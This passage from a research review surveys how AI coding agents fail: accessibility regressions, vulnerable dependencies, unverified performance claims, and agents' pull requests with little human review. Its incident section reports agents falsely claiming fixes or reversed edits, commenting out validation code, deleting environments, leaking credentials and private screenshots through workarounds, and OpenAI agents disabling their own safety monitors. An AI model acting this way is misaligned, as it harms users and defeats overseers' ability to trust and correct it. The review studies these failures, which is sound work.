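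Eighty of the 90 sites passed every functional test, but all 90 had accessibility violations. The average site had 80.43 elements with a violation, with a range of 2 to 425. Every site had text with poor contrast, which affected about 63 elements per site. One badly chosen grey can appear in every label, so these are not 63 separate mistakes.

The average accessibility score was 88.33 out of 100, which is worse than it sounds. The score starts at 100 and drops by half a point for each percent of elements with a violation and for each percent of checkable criteria the site breaks. A site with violations in 20% of its elements that broke 3% of the criteria would still score 88.5.

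The choice of model had a significant effect, with Sonnet 5 averaging 92.85 and GPT-5.6 Sol 84.77. Neither the agent program nor the reasoning effort made a significant difference. Scores averaged 88.06 at low effort and 89.47 at high effort. The best and worst of three runs of the same configuration differed by 6.6 points on average, so the study could easily have missed a small effect of effort.

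Agents mentioned accessibility in 39 of the 81 runs with readable reasoning. They spent about half their actions on verification but didn't check accessibility in any of the 90 runs. Many apparently knew about the requirement and didn't think to test it.

Huq and colleagues then repeated 24 of the builds with a "skill", a file of instructions and tools that an agent can load when it seems relevant. A general accessibility skill raised the average score from 88.06 to 92.13. Another skill, with scripts that measure contrast, cut the share of elements with poor contrast from 12.53% to 3.98%. Neither skill produced a fully accessible site.

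The general skill also lowered functional correctness from 97.4% to 78.4%, while the contrast skill lowered it only to 94.3%. These were new builds, so the comparison doesn't show an agent breaking a site that had worked. The drop resembles the security experiment in which agents lost working solutions after choosing likely weaknesses for themselves. A narrow instruction with a script to run seems to have distracted the agents less than general advice.

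Some agents with the general skill also gave controls more descriptive hidden names that no longer contained the visible text. These names may help someone using a screen reader, but someone using voice control will say the words on the button and get no response.

### Repairs that add new violations

Oyelayo and colleagues had the model Kimi K2.5 repair 308 existing pages with violations. In a single attempt, it reduced the average from 3.98 violations per page to 1.68. It improved 80.2% of the pages, but only 25.7% had no detectable violations afterward. About 30% of the repairs also changed the page's structure too much to pass a structural similarity check.

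The table gives counts from pages that they published as examples, so it shows what can happen and not how often.

| Page | Violations counted | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home page | Content outside the page's marked regions | 10 | 6 |
| Home page | Links without readable text | 8 | 5 |
| Home page | Text with poor contrast | 7 | 3 |
| Checkout page | Content outside the page's marked regions | 9 | 4 |
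| Checkout page | Scrolling areas that a keyboard can't reach | 3 | 1 |
| Car news page | All layout violations | 2 | 3 |
| Car news page | All semantic violations that the checker can detect | 11 | 15 |
| Car news page | All syntactic violations | 4 | 6 |

All the published counts for individual rules fell, but the total number of faults on the car news page rose from 17 to 24. In one of the new faults, the model hid part of the page from screen readers but left the controls inside it reachable by keyboard. Oyelayo and colleagues conclude that the model makes good local corrections but loses track of rules that apply to the whole page.

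*A11YRepair* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how two reasonable repairs can conflict. Three icons on a page had no text for screen readers. An agent fixed two of them by adding a title inside each icon's code. It later fixed the third by adding a label where the page inserts icons. That label also affected the others, so their hidden names no longer matched the visible text, which created two new violations.

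Their system, A11YRepair, tries to avoid this by grouping violations before repairing them. It groups them by the part of the page they belong to, then uses a language model to merge or split the groups. After finding the relevant source files, it divides each group by WCAG criterion and situation, separating small text with poor contrast from large text, for example. It then writes one coordinated patch for each final group.

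The main test compared A11YRepair with GUIRepair, an existing repair system, on 60 real web projects with 8,886 violations. GUIRepair received the violations either all together or one at a time. The fourth column is derived from the published figures.

| Method | Net reduction in violations | New violations | New violations per 100 removed | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GUIRepair, all together | 36.3% | 456 | 12 | $19 |
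| GUIRepair, one at a time | 60.1% | 2,387 | 31 | $480 |
| A11YRepair, in groups | 76.8% | 679 | 9 | $160 |

Fixing violations one at a time removed slightly more of the original violations than A11YRepair's grouped fixes did (87% compared with 84%). Grouping gave a better overall result because it introduced fewer new violations. Some of the new violations may be old ones that moved, which would inflate the counts for every method.

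In a test of A11YRepair on ten projects, three rounds of repair guided by a checker's feedback increased the net reduction in violations from 75.4% to 87.5% and cut new violations from 171 to 55. Oyelayo and colleagues, however, found that repeated attempts raised the cost by 52% without any benefit. They suggest that their feedback was too general and that naming the exact faulty element might have worked better.

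In both repair studies, most of the damage from accessibility fixes was to accessibility itself. Neither study tested whether an accessible page stays accessible after an agent fixes an ordinary bug on it, so the rate of such failures is still unknown.

### Barriers that only people notice

Huang and colleagues inspected the final repairs by hand and found six regressions that the checker had missed. In five, a new colour had enough contrast but weakened a visual difference that showed users, for example, which menu item they were pointing at. The sixth changed the page's spacing. Six is few compared with the more than 2,000 violations repaired, but a checker that examines a page in only one state can't detect a colour problem that appears only in another.

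Counts from checkers are also a poor guide to what disabled people experience. Huq and colleagues asked three blind testers to use some of the websites. The testers reported ten, seven and five problems on a meal planner with 15 flagged elements, but only two, two and three on a travel journal with 25. Poor contrast, the most common violation in the study, doesn't affect someone who can't see the page.

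AccessGuru uses a language model to look for semantic violations that rule-based checkers miss. Fathallah and colleagues compared its corrections with those of human developers for 55 violations and found an average similarity of 77%. Similar wording is only indirect evidence that an image description is useful, because the best text depends on why the image is on the page. In a shop, the description of a shoe photograph may need to include the colour and style, but in an article about the company it may need only the brand name.

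## Records of agents' pull requests and maintainers' judgements of them

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks, often because each contained a known trap. Pull requests on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, show what agents submit when given ordinary work and how maintainers respond. These records rarely show whether an accepted change later caused harm.

### The AIDev dataset

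Most studies of these records use AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by coding agents such as Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. According to *Merged, Not Measured*, the dataset grew from 932,791 agent pull requests in an early 2026 release to 2.7 million in version 4. Only 71,677 of those belong to projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), the usual cut-off to exclude personal and abandoned projects.

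AIDev records which agent made each pull request, how the agent described it and whether the maintainers merged it. For popular projects it usually includes the changed lines too. It doesn't record what the user asked for or what the user corrected before submitting.

The dataset identifies agents' pull requests by traces such as a known account, a branch name that begins with "codex/" or a line that credits Claude. If a person submits an agent's patch under their own name and leaves no such trace, the patch counts as human work. This probably makes agents and people look more alike than they are.

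### Dependencies with known vulnerabilities

A patch that adds or updates an outside package can pass every test and still bring in a published vulnerability. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) extracted 117,062 dependency changes from a subset of AIDev. They looked up each new version in a public database, counting only vulnerabilities disclosed before the pull request opened. Some figures in the table are calculated from their published counts.

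| | Agents | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Package versions added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of these for which a patched version already existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Share of these that needed a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerable versions per 100 pull requests | 2.8 | 10.0 |

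Agents did worse than people per version chosen but better per pull request, because human pull requests changed nearly ten dependencies on average and agents' pull requests changed fewer than two. The rate per version is a better measure of the quality of a single choice, while the rate per pull request is more useful to a maintainer who wants to know how many vulnerable packages a queue of submissions will contain.

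The difference per version also disappears for critical vulnerabilities. Agents' choices introduced 290 and people's introduced 305, or about 7.7 and 7.6 per thousand versions, so the overall gap comes from less severe flaws.

The need for major upgrades is perhaps more worrying, because moving from version 1 to version 2, for example, often changes how other code must call the package. Removing the vulnerability may therefore break something else. Agents may choose older versions because those were current when their training data was collected, although Singla and colleagues did not test this.

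Agents' pull requests removed 826 vulnerable package versions and introduced 924, adding 98 overall, while people's pull requests removed 1,316 more than they introduced. People may have done more of the routine security updates. Singla and colleagues don't know whether the two groups had similar tasks, and they offer the human figures only as context. The data cover every kind of pull request, not just repairs, and a program may never run the vulnerable part of a package.

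This is probably the easiest failure in this section to prevent. The researchers found all 924 versions by automatic lookup, and a project could run the same lookup before merging anything.

### How often agents add a dependency

In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion from the same subset of AIDev. Agents imported a library in 29.5% of 26,760 pull requests across four groups of programming languages, but added a new dependency in only 1.3%. They specified a version for 75% of the packages they added, which were mostly testing and development tools that are often left out of the finished product.

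This could be consistent with the vulnerability figures, because 1.3% is a share of pull requests and 2.46% is a share of package versions. An agent that starts a new project may add dozens of packages at once. The 345 pull requests that added any packages added 2,128 in total, an average of about six each.

But the different denominators explain only part of the difference. Singla and colleagues counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents, 45% of which were additions. That is about 24,000 additions, or 71 per 100 pull requests, while Twist and Zhang's count works out to 8 per 100. Twist and Zhang left out some languages, but the 6,836 pull requests they excluded would have to average more than three additions each to close the gap.

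The two studies' rules for finding dependencies in text probably match different things. Twist and Zhang found that only nine of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests added a dependency, which seems low for languages whose programmers rely heavily on small packages. Singla and colleagues may have counted some packages more than once, for instance when a project listed them in several files. The number of new packages that agents add therefore remains uncertain by a factor of about nine.

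### Performance fixes run again

For *Merged, Not Measured*, researchers identified 1,262 performance fixes by six agents in 582 projects. Agents often claimed a speed-up, but only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark. The researchers therefore chose 30 merged fixes and built each program with and without the fix. They ran the same operation 12 times on each version at each of three workload sizes.

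Eighteen of the 30 fixes were at least 5% faster at the largest size and matched any figure the agent had claimed. Three were faster but fell short of the claim, six showed no gain of at least 5%, and three were slower. Results also depended on the workload. One fix, which replaced a simple scan with a binary search, was 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys but 9% slower on the four keys in the pull request's own test.

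The agents' tests were little help in telling these outcomes apart. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they also passed on that code. In another fix, a test required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds, but the function took only about 0.04 milliseconds without the fix.

The more important result for cross-domain failures comes from tests that the researchers generated for every changed line and ran on the old and new versions of the code. In 14 of the 30 fixes, the new version behaved differently in a way the description didn't mention. In ten of those, it failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function was meant to handle.

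| Merged performance fix | Change that the description did not mention |
| --- | --- |
| Lookup in a compact map | Misses a key if someone inserted the keys in descending order |
| Permission check | A failed condition on one role hides a permission that the role should inherit |
| Rate limiter | Lets a blocked client through once more than 1,024 clients are active |
| Covariance calculation | Loses accuracy on numbers with a large constant offset |
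| Compiler | Produces text where a number belongs |

The permission check and rate limiter cases are cross-domain failures, in which a change meant to improve performance altered who can use the system or how much they can use it. The other three cases are regressions in the function the agent was improving.

These 30 fixes aren't a random sample. The researchers chose ones they could run without a network, database or user interface, which favours small, self-contained changes and excludes the slow database queries that cause many real problems. They also didn't put human fixes through the same tests, so nobody knows whether people would do better than 14 in 30. People's optimisations go wrong too. In an earlier study cited in the paper, 16% of 98 human optimisations of JavaScript slowed the program down on at least one JavaScript engine.

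The researchers also managed to run 23 fixes that maintainers had rejected, all of which claimed a measured improvement. Six of the claims held up, four held up partly, and 13 failed. One change made a calendar program 25% slower and caused it to return only half the available time slots for one time zone. The researchers used fewer runs and a different standard for the rejected fixes than for the merged ones, so comparing the two groups doesn't show that maintainers can recognise good fixes.

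### Costs that nobody records

Some performance fixes achieve the claimed speedup but use more of another resource. A cache, for example, keeps results in memory so that the program doesn't have to compute them again. If the pull request mentions only the time saved, the maintainers can't judge whether the speedup is worth the extra memory.

Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, examined how often pull request authors report such drawbacks. They compared 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people, collected up to June 2026. Both groups came from the same set of projects, whereas the human pull requests in the subset that Singla and colleagues used came only from projects with at least 500 stars.

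Agents and people gave some kind of evidence about equally often (82.3% and 80.6%), but in each group only about half of that evidence included a performance figure. In the rest, the author typically reasoned from the code that it should run faster.

Ninety-six caching and buffering pull requests included a benchmark or a profile (a record of where a program spends its time) to support a reported benefit such as a faster run. Only 29 of those also included a figure for memory use, with 17 showing an increase and 12 a decrease. The researchers' text search found no memory figure in the other 67. People reported increased memory use about as rarely as agents did (17.1% of cases versus 18.2%), so agents may have learned the omission from human pull requests.

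Because figures are missing, researchers can't use these records to find out how often a gain in speed caused a loss elsewhere. A missing figure doesn't mean that the loss was large, and many caches are small.

Among agents' pull requests with evidence, the share that relied mainly on benchmarks rose from 31.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 60.1% a year later, slightly above the human share. But Peng and colleagues did not run any code, and they warn that agents may have learned to write convincing benchmark reports without measuring any better. The failed claims in *Merged, Not Measured*, from pull requests up to October 2025, suggest that maintainers should rerun a benchmark before they rely on it.

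### Code and infrastructure in one change

Agents sometimes change a program and the files that test or deploy it in the same pull request. This is risky because those files often determine which checks run. If an agent edits the test pipeline to get its patch through, a check that should have caught a problem may no longer run.

In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied 26,999 merged pull requests from AIDev and a second dataset, MOSAIC-3M, which also contains human work. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and infrastructure. To estimate the effect of the infrastructure change, they matched each of these with a pull request that changed only application code and came from the same agent. The two also had to involve the same part of the project, the same group of languages and a similar number of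 application files, and either both or neither had to change tests.

In AIDev, changes that people reviewed took 3.24 times as long to merge if they included infrastructure, a median delay of about 13 hours. But between 43.1% and 56.2% of the agents' mixed changes, depending on the dataset, had no outside review. Half of these merged in under 31 minutes.

People's changes were more likely than agents' changes to receive a human review. In MOSAIC-3M, the share of people's changes that a human reviewed was almost the same without infrastructure (72.2%) and with it (73.4%), but the share for agents fell from 52.5% to 36.2% when the changes included infrastructure. In AIDev, the share for agents rose from 47.5% to 53.1%, so the fall may be specific to one collection of projects. Among contributors without permission to change the project directly, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower for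 agents. If a person's change had a 72% chance of review, an agent's would have a chance of about 48%.

The researchers describe the study as causal, but matching removes only the differences they measured. A change that needs new infrastructure may also be more urgent or more complicated in ways that a file count doesn't measure. The AIDev part also leaves out the 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests that had no usable list of files. Most importantly, the study measures delay and review, so it shows that many risky changes get little attention, but not how many of them broke a deployment or disabled a check.

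### Patches that passed the tests but were not ready to merge

The records include maintainers' decisions but often not their reasons. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has examined patches directly. In August 2025, it gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large projects, a JavaScript library for numerical computing and a web annotation tool. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent's patches passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

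METR's researchers then read 15 patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood, though four had passed all the tests.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
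| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Problems outside the core function were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed. Four patches is a very small sample, but Yu and colleagues also found no association between passing tests and satisfying constraints in a much larger set.

The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch ready, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. The quickest of the passing patches would have taken 15 minutes. These are rough guesses by people who didn't write the original code, but 26 minutes is about a third of the time the maintainers needed to do the whole task themselves.

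Most of these faults are broken project rules, and few would harm a user. The projects' conventions were public and well documented, so the agent could have found them. But both projects have unusually high standards, and a small company might have accepted some of the same patches. The agent was also basic and used an early 2025 model.

METR's later study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used real maintainers and more patches. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which are all in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 AI-generated patches. They would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the share at one half to two thirds, depending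 on the model.

Maintainers can disagree or make mistakes, so METR also had them judge human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and adjusted for the results. If maintainers accepted 70% of those patches and 35% of an agent's, for example, the agent's patches would be accepted half as often as the human ones, and the raw 35% would make them look worse than they are. The result of roughly one half already includes this adjustment.

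The August result is compatible with this later figure. If half of all passing patches were acceptable, a reviewer would still reject four out of four about 6% of the time. The agent in August was also weaker than some of those in the later study.

A summary by daily.dev lists the reasons for rejection as poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of core functionality. Damage to unrelated code is the closest to a cross-domain failure. Poor quality may make future work harder without breaking any current requirement, and a failure of core functionality means the tests were too weak for the task itself. The rejection rate of one half is therefore an upper limit, possibly much too high, on how often these maintainers saw a working patch break something elsewhere. The rejection rate could also miss violations that the maintainers didn't notice.

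METR cautions that, unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback. A maintainer who asks for a missing test or a different design may get an acceptable patch on the second attempt. The study measures how much one can infer from a passing score about a first attempt. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025.

### Why maintainers merge or reject a change

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read the discussions, test results and later edits for 717 pull requests by agents to test whether every rejected one could be treated as a failure and every merged one as a success.

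Of the 353 rejected pull requests, 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, for example because the change duplicated other work or nobody had touched it for a while. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. Clear failures accounted for 47.8% of Codex's rejected pull requests and 24.2% of Devin's.

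None of these categories separates out hidden failures. A maintainer who rejects a working patch because it breaks an unwritten security policy may explain this in a comment or just close the pull request. *Merged, Not Measured* found even fewer explanations for rejected performance fixes, with no stated reason in 61% of 480 rejections. Reviewers named a regression or an incorrect result in 8% and asked for a measurement in only 3%.

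The merged pull requests are slightly more informative. Reviewers helped with 56 of the 364 in the sample (15.4%). In half of these cases the agent acted on their comments, and in the other half they made the edits themselves. According to Peralta and colleagues, this help usually concerned missing tests, the configuration of automatic checks or the project's conventions rather than the core function. This is direct evidence that reviewers sometimes supply requirements the agent has missed. But 79.1% of the merged pull requests had no visible feedback or correction, either because they needed none or because nobody looked closely.

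The owner of an audio display library merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes, without a comment. The fix was supposed to store some frequency data so that zooming wouldn't compute it again, but *Merged, Not Measured* reports that the new code never sets the variable that marks the stored data as usable. The program therefore repeats the calculation every time it draws decoded audio.

In five projects with many pull requests from both agents and people, the merge rate was 41% for agents' pull requests and 80% for people's. Much of the difference comes from people who merge their own work without waiting for approval, which agents usually can't do. If we count only merges by someone other than the author, the rates are 39% for agents and 35% for people.

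In one case, the AI agent Devin submitted a pull request deleting two lines from crewAI, a library for building AI agents. The pull request received only an automated review, and Devin closed it eight days later. Four weeks after that, a human developer submitted the same deletion, and it was merged in 14 minutes. Any study that measures quality by whether code was merged would count the agent's change as a failure and the developer's identical change as a success.

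A project's history of merging agent pull requests predicts the outcome of a new one better than the evidence in the pull request does. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of new performance fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. Adding a test made no detectable difference to acceptance. An agent that learned only from merges would therefore learn little about whether its fixes still met a project's other requirements.

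### Bugs found after the merge

The most direct way to measure harm would be to follow accepted changes and see what breaks. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) comes closest to this. It compares 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones in popular Python projects, looking for bug-inducing commits, which are changes later found to have introduced a bug. Agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

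This is good evidence that accepted work by agents does not cause far more ordinary bugs than accepted work by people. Part of the reason may be that people give agents easier jobs. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues report that agents did mostly repetitive, well-structured tasks. Reviewers may also have rejected the worst patches from both groups.

The result is weaker evidence about unchecked constraints, because a bug enters such a count only after someone notices it, fixes it and connects the fix to the earlier change. Most of the agents came out in 2025 and the data collection ended that November, so many of the changes had only a few months to cause visible trouble. A licence conflict or an unlabelled button may never lead to a bug report. By the same measure, Debian's change to OpenSSL would have looked harmless for almost 20 months.

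## Incident reports from coding agents in use

Incident reports start with harm that someone has noticed, such as a leaked password or an unexpected cloud bill, and trace it back to what an agent did, whereas studies of pull requests start with a change and look for harm. Incident reports can therefore describe damage that no reviewer would have seen in the code.

### Complaints on GitHub

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues from the official GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. They looked for unintended harm during ordinary use and excluded deliberate attacks. A vote among three language models narrowed the issues to 789 candidates. The first author and two annotators then read the candidates and removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs without operational impact, leaving 547 confirmed incidents. The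 filtering favoured precision, so it probably missed incidents with thin descriptions.

The researchers labelled each incident by type of failure, the user's task, contributing factors, severity and damage. The first author drew up the initial labels from research papers and 118 of the issues. Two annotators practised on 100 issues and then independently labelled test sets of 30 and 39. Their agreement with the first author, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93 and 1.00, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. All three then labelled the remaining issues and settled disagreements by discussion.

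These scores show that the annotators applied the labels consistently, but the labels could still be wrong because, for each incident, all the annotators read the same user's complaint, often without the prompt given to the agent.

On a five-point severity scale, 326 of the 547 incidents (60%) were rated high or critical. A high rating means recovery took extensive manual work, and a critical rating means immediate, irreversible harm. More than 65% of the incidents arose while an agent was fixing a bug or setting up and configuring a system.

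That last figure isn't direct evidence about fixes that cause damage elsewhere. In many of the bug-fixing incidents, the agent failed to fix the bug and then claimed that it had. People also use agents for a great deal of bug fixing, and nobody counted the successful fixes.

An incident can have several labels, and the two most common fit cross-domain failures poorly. In 221 incidents the agent ignored an instruction, and in 134 it did something destructive, such as deleting 3,421 lines of working code. Either label can apply even if the visible task failed. If a user forbids changes to a file and the agent edits it anyway, the user has stated the requirement and can easily check it. Users also tend to notice a deleted database quickly, and the agent often has not fixed anything by deleting it. The cases below therefore leave out plain disobedience and data loss.

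The following labels are closer to the subject.

| Label | Incidents | What it covers | How well it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secrets leakage | 44 | Exposed credentials or private data | Well, if the agent exposed them while solving another problem; the label also covers models that repeat memorised training data |
| Insecure practices | 41 | Code that works but breaks basic security rules | Well |
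| Evasive repair | 13 | Hiding an error or failing test instead of correcting the cause | Only if the hidden code enforced some other requirement |
| Resource overprovisioning | 2 | Renting far more computing capacity than the task needs | Well |
| Copyright violation | 1 | Using another company's restricted source code | Well |

These add up to 101 labels, or about 18% of the incidents if no incident has more than one of them. The true share of cross-domain failures could be lower, because some leaks had nothing to do with a fix, or higher, because some cross-domain failures may have been given other labels.

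Al Hasan and Biswas also inferred causes, attributing 141 incidents to agents treating security-critical files like any other file and 122 to shortcuts that removed a visible error without repairing its cause. Both explanations are consistent with the theory that agents work towards the result they can see. However, they are guesses based on complaints, since public issues rarely include a full record of the session.

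### Four incidents in detail

A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure on Microsoft Azure for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent didn't check the size of the data, the price tiers or what the developer already had. It chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and created duplicate app services and storage accounts. There was no error to clear in this case, and the setup appeared to succeed, but cost was an unchecked constraint. The developer noticed six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived for a system that should have cost about $30.

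A budget alert would have been an adequate checker. At $375 a month, the database alone costs $50 in four days.

Al Hasan and Biswas found financial loss in 48 incidents and attribute it mainly to overprovisioning, but only two incidents have that label. Most of the losses must have had other causes, so this case is a clear example of a cost failure but may not be typical.

Another developer asked an agent to debug an endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) that was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's machine, found production secrets in a file called .env.server and put them into a command that called the endpoint. The secrets then appeared in the logs of an outside service. The agent could have asked for a test credential instead. Nobody checked the requirement that credentials stay out of commands and logs.

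The developer noticed and complained on GitHub, though Al Hasan and Biswas don't report how soon. In the complaint's title, the developer objects that Claude Code also sends secrets to Anthropic's servers when it reads them. Whatever a tool returns goes back to the model, so once the agent has opened the file, the file's contents have left the machine, even if the agent never uses them.

**The incompatible library.** In September 2025, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live service on Cloudflare Workers, a platform that runs programs in its own restricted environment. The agent imported an Amazon storage library without checking that it would work there, declared the job complete and pushed the code. The service crashed because the new code needed DOMParser, a component that web browsers provide but Cloudflare Workers lacked. The developer learned of the incompatibility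 from the crash and had to urgently restore the earlier version.

In the same session, the agent edited a configuration file after the developer had forbidden changes to existing code, then falsely claimed to have reversed the edit. A compatibility test would have caught the bad import, but not the forbidden edit or the false claim.

**The disabled checks.** A user asked an agent to resolve type mismatches, errors that occur when code receives the wrong kind of data. The agent removed the errors by turning the offending code into comments, which the computer ignores, and left notes to finish it later. Al Hasan and Biswas describe the disabled code as validation logic in one place and as security logic in another. If the code only checked the format of data, the agent merely hid a bug, but if it also kept intruders out, the agent removed a protection, as GenProg did when it deleted an overflow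 guard.

The user evidently noticed while the agent was still working, because the complaint quotes the agent's reply, "I was taking shortcuts by commenting out code". The edits themselves show that the agent disabled the code. The agent's explanation is less reliable evidence, because a language model can write a plausible account of its own conduct whether or not the account is correct.

### Exposures in 2026

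*PixelLeak*, which the security company Glow published in September 2026, gives a clearer example of a successful task with a hidden problem. Developers had asked agents to change the look of a program and show reviewers screenshots from before and after the change. GitHub lets people attach images to a pull request through a web browser, but not from the command line, where the agents were working. Many of them put the images in a public repository and linked to them from the private pull request, which made the screenshots visible to everyone as well as the reviewers.

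Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent published a utility company's billing records while verifying a fix to an internal billing screen. A financial firm's images included a withdrawal screen for a named client.

To see how this happens, Glow asked Claude Code, running Opus 5, to change the colour of a heading in a private Minesweeper project, then read the agent's reasoning. The agent noted that GitHub would not display images from a private repository in the pull request's description. It was also trying to keep extra files out of the project. It concluded that "the only way" to meet both requirements was to host the images elsewhere, so it created a public repository for them.

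The agent carefully considered two requirements and met both, but it broke an unstated third, which was to keep unreleased work private. It could have told the developer that it couldn't attach the images. An agent that treats a blocked step as a problem to solve may not consider that option, particularly if the workaround produces exactly what the user asked for.

Company security teams were unlikely to see the leak. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own user name, outside the company's account. Scanners for leaked secrets also read text, not images.

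At one software company, the workaround also spread. Agents began publishing screenshots in early July, and within a week more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill to use on every task. They uploaded over a thousand images and recordings, with descriptions of features weeks or months from release. Violations like these are not independent, because one bad solution can become the standard procedure for many later tasks.

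Glow has a commercial interest in such findings. Agents also did not choose the method in every case. About a third of the affected organisations had developers who used gitshot, a small open-source program that publishes screenshots for code review. At several large organisations the agent found gitshot by itself, but elsewhere a person may have picked it.

Credentials also continued to leak, much as they had in the .env.server case. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the computer instead and exposed live passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and the article attributes the problem to agents' failure to remember earlier warnings. A block on reading the file would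 apply in every session, even if a warning given in conversation did not carry over.

### Outages with disputed causes

An agent's part in an outage is harder to establish, partly because the operator holds most of the evidence and has a reputation to protect. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, failed for 13 hours, mainly affecting China. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had used Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make some changes. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

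The Decoder reports that Amazon blamed user error and badly configured access controls, and called the involvement of AI a coincidence. It also quotes a senior employee who knew of at least two outages after engineers let an agent resolve an issue without intervention. The employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

These accounts are compatible, since the agent may have chosen a drastic repair and the access controls may have allowed it. The case belongs here because the deletion was part of the repair. Rebuilding an environment can clear a fault, but customers need the service to stay up in the meantime. If the reports are right, the agent's plan did not ensure that.

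Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one that blocked checkout and account access for six hours. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents cited a "trend of incidents" connected with AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one incident had directly involved AI tools, and that its root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. By Amazon's account, no agent's repair caused the outage, though AI may have contributed to it.

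Another group of outages, in November 2026, shows how easily people can blame agents by mistake. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, summarises Microsoft's initial report on a failure that took down Outlook and Teams. In July, Microsoft had released a fix for the servers that handle incoming traffic. A bug in the fix made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load, which first occurred more than three months later. This was a cross-domain failure, since a repair damaged reliability, but Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with it.

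AI may have played an indirect part in other failures that month. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that IT teams were rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found, and that some of their patches caused system failures. Only failures caused by an agent's own action are evidence of how agents repair software, but a count of "AI outages" taken from headlines could also include engineers' mistakes with AI tools and hurried patches for flaws that AI found.

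In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents had disabled or weakened its safety monitoring during internal coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

### Harm that goes unreported

These sources don't count fixes that caused no trouble, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The 547 incidents are 3.3% of the GitHub issues that Al Hasan and Biswas screened, but that is a share of complaints, not of tasks. The number of incidents also rises when more people use a tool. Labels for new incidents roughly doubled from June to July 2025, which may reflect greater use rather than worse agents. Many of the complaints concern Claude Code because it is popular and has a busy issue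 tracker.

Counting organisations instead of incidents does not solve this. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. That figure is consistent with very different failure rates per change. An organisation that releases 1,000 AI-written changes a year would have an 80% chance of at least one outage if about one change in 620 caused one. An organisation that releases 100 a year would have the same chance if the failure rate were ten times as high.

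Reports also give a distorted picture of which failures are common. A failure enters a public tracker only if someone notices it, traces it to the agent and posts it. Suppose agents cause 1,000 broken logins and 1,000 licence conflicts. If users notice 90% of the broken logins, trace 80% of those to the agent and post 5% of the ones they trace, there will be 36 reports. If they notice only 2% of the licence conflicts, trace 30% of those and again post 5%, there will be 0.3 reports on average. The tracker would then show 120 times as many broken logins as licence conflicts, even though the two are equally common.

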